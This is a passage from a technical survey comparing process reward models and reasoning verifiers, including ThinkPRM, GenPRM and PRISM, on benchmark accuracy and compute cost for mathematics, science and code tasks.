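Reasoning added 15 points with the same 23,000 training examples. A single verification scored less than two points higher than the best-known one-pass PRM of the same size, which had about 15 times as much training data. Eight verifications by the small model beat one pass by the 72B model, but they are probably slower. If each verification is as long as a 4,000-token solution, the eight together take about 3.2 GPU-seconds at the earlier speeds, while the 72B model processes the solution in about 1.4.

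Written critiques also help models correct their solutions. Zhao and colleagues passed GenPRM's comments on the faulty steps back to the model that had written the solution. Over three rounds, Gemma-3-12B's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 55.4. With Gemma's own critiques, the average reached only 50.8.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed even less data in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 written verifications containing about 8,000 step labels and compared it with a one-pass PRM trained on 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench and about 5 points higher when guiding beam search on MATH. On physics questions, it led by 8 points with 32 candidate solutions. The one-pass PRM's accuracy dropped sharply at that number, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution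 that the PRM overrates.

However, ThinkPRM generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per verification, and these selection and search tests held the number of solutions constant but not the compute. In the break-even formula, a reasoning PRM has a small F and a large c. It therefore suits a developer who has few labels and few queries, while a one-pass PRM is a better fit when there are many of both.

Lee and colleagues found that one-pass scorers took 0.0005 seconds per solution. With ten verifications per solution, a reasoning PRM took 0.031 seconds and a reasoning ORM 0.057, or about 60 and 115 times as long. The reasoning scorers were better in mathematics. Outside mathematics, scoring individual steps brought no advantage. Across 14 subjects, from law to engineering, the reasoning ORM did best and the reasoning PRM worst, while one-pass ORMs and PRMs were about equal.

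### Strong reasoning models and long solutions

Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to the length of solutions. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently, it accepts every step of a correct five-step solution 90% of the time, but every step of a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time. PRMs are also usually trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong, although reasoning models often notice a mistake and recover. In ProcessBench, 15% of solutions contain an error but reach the right answer, and the PRMs did particularly badly on these.

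Long solutions cause other problems too. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), an older PRM ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first among nine models even though Phi-4-Reasoning repeated itself, because each repeated step was valid. A rubric-based judge ranked it eighth. Training a PRM on long solutions is also difficult. *Athena* (2025) used a reasoning model to complete partial solutions, but the model recovered from so many mistakes that over 98% of steps were labeled "correct".

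*PRISM* (2026) tested step scores on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its "PRM" is the same model with a prompt, so it counts as a judge here. The model writes ten solutions, and in each of five rounds the software copies high-scoring solutions over low-scoring ones. The model then rewrites every solution using the judge's comments. If the score s changes to s′, the software accepts the rewrite with probability

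min(1, (s′/s)^1.25)

so a rewrite that halves the score still has a 42% chance, which keeps some variety in the pool. A vote weighted by the scores gives the final answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two mathematics competitions and on graduate-level science questions, with the paper's cost estimates:

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 | $0.08 |
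| Majority vote, ten solutions | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 | $0.87 |
| Vote weighted by step scores | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | $4.03 |
| *PRISM* | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | $6.76 |
| One solution from gpt-oss-120b | 77.8 | 68.9 | 69.7 | $0.20 |

Step scores made no clear difference when used only to choose among finished solutions. Using them to guide rewriting gave large gains over voting but cost nearly eight times as much. Most of that improvement seems to come from the rewriting itself, since Recursive Self-Aggregation, which repeatedly merges solutions without step scores, did about as well for 40% less. A developer who can run the larger model can get most of the science result at a thirtieth of the cost.

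*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports bigger gains from selection alone, from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT. These gains are measured against a single attempt, though, and plain voting added 18 points to gpt-oss-20b's single-attempt score on AIME 2025. The paper's result on the software bugs of SWE-bench Lite is more persuasive because the answers are patches, so a simple vote isn't available. Selection raised the share of bugs fixed from 23.5% to 33.0%.
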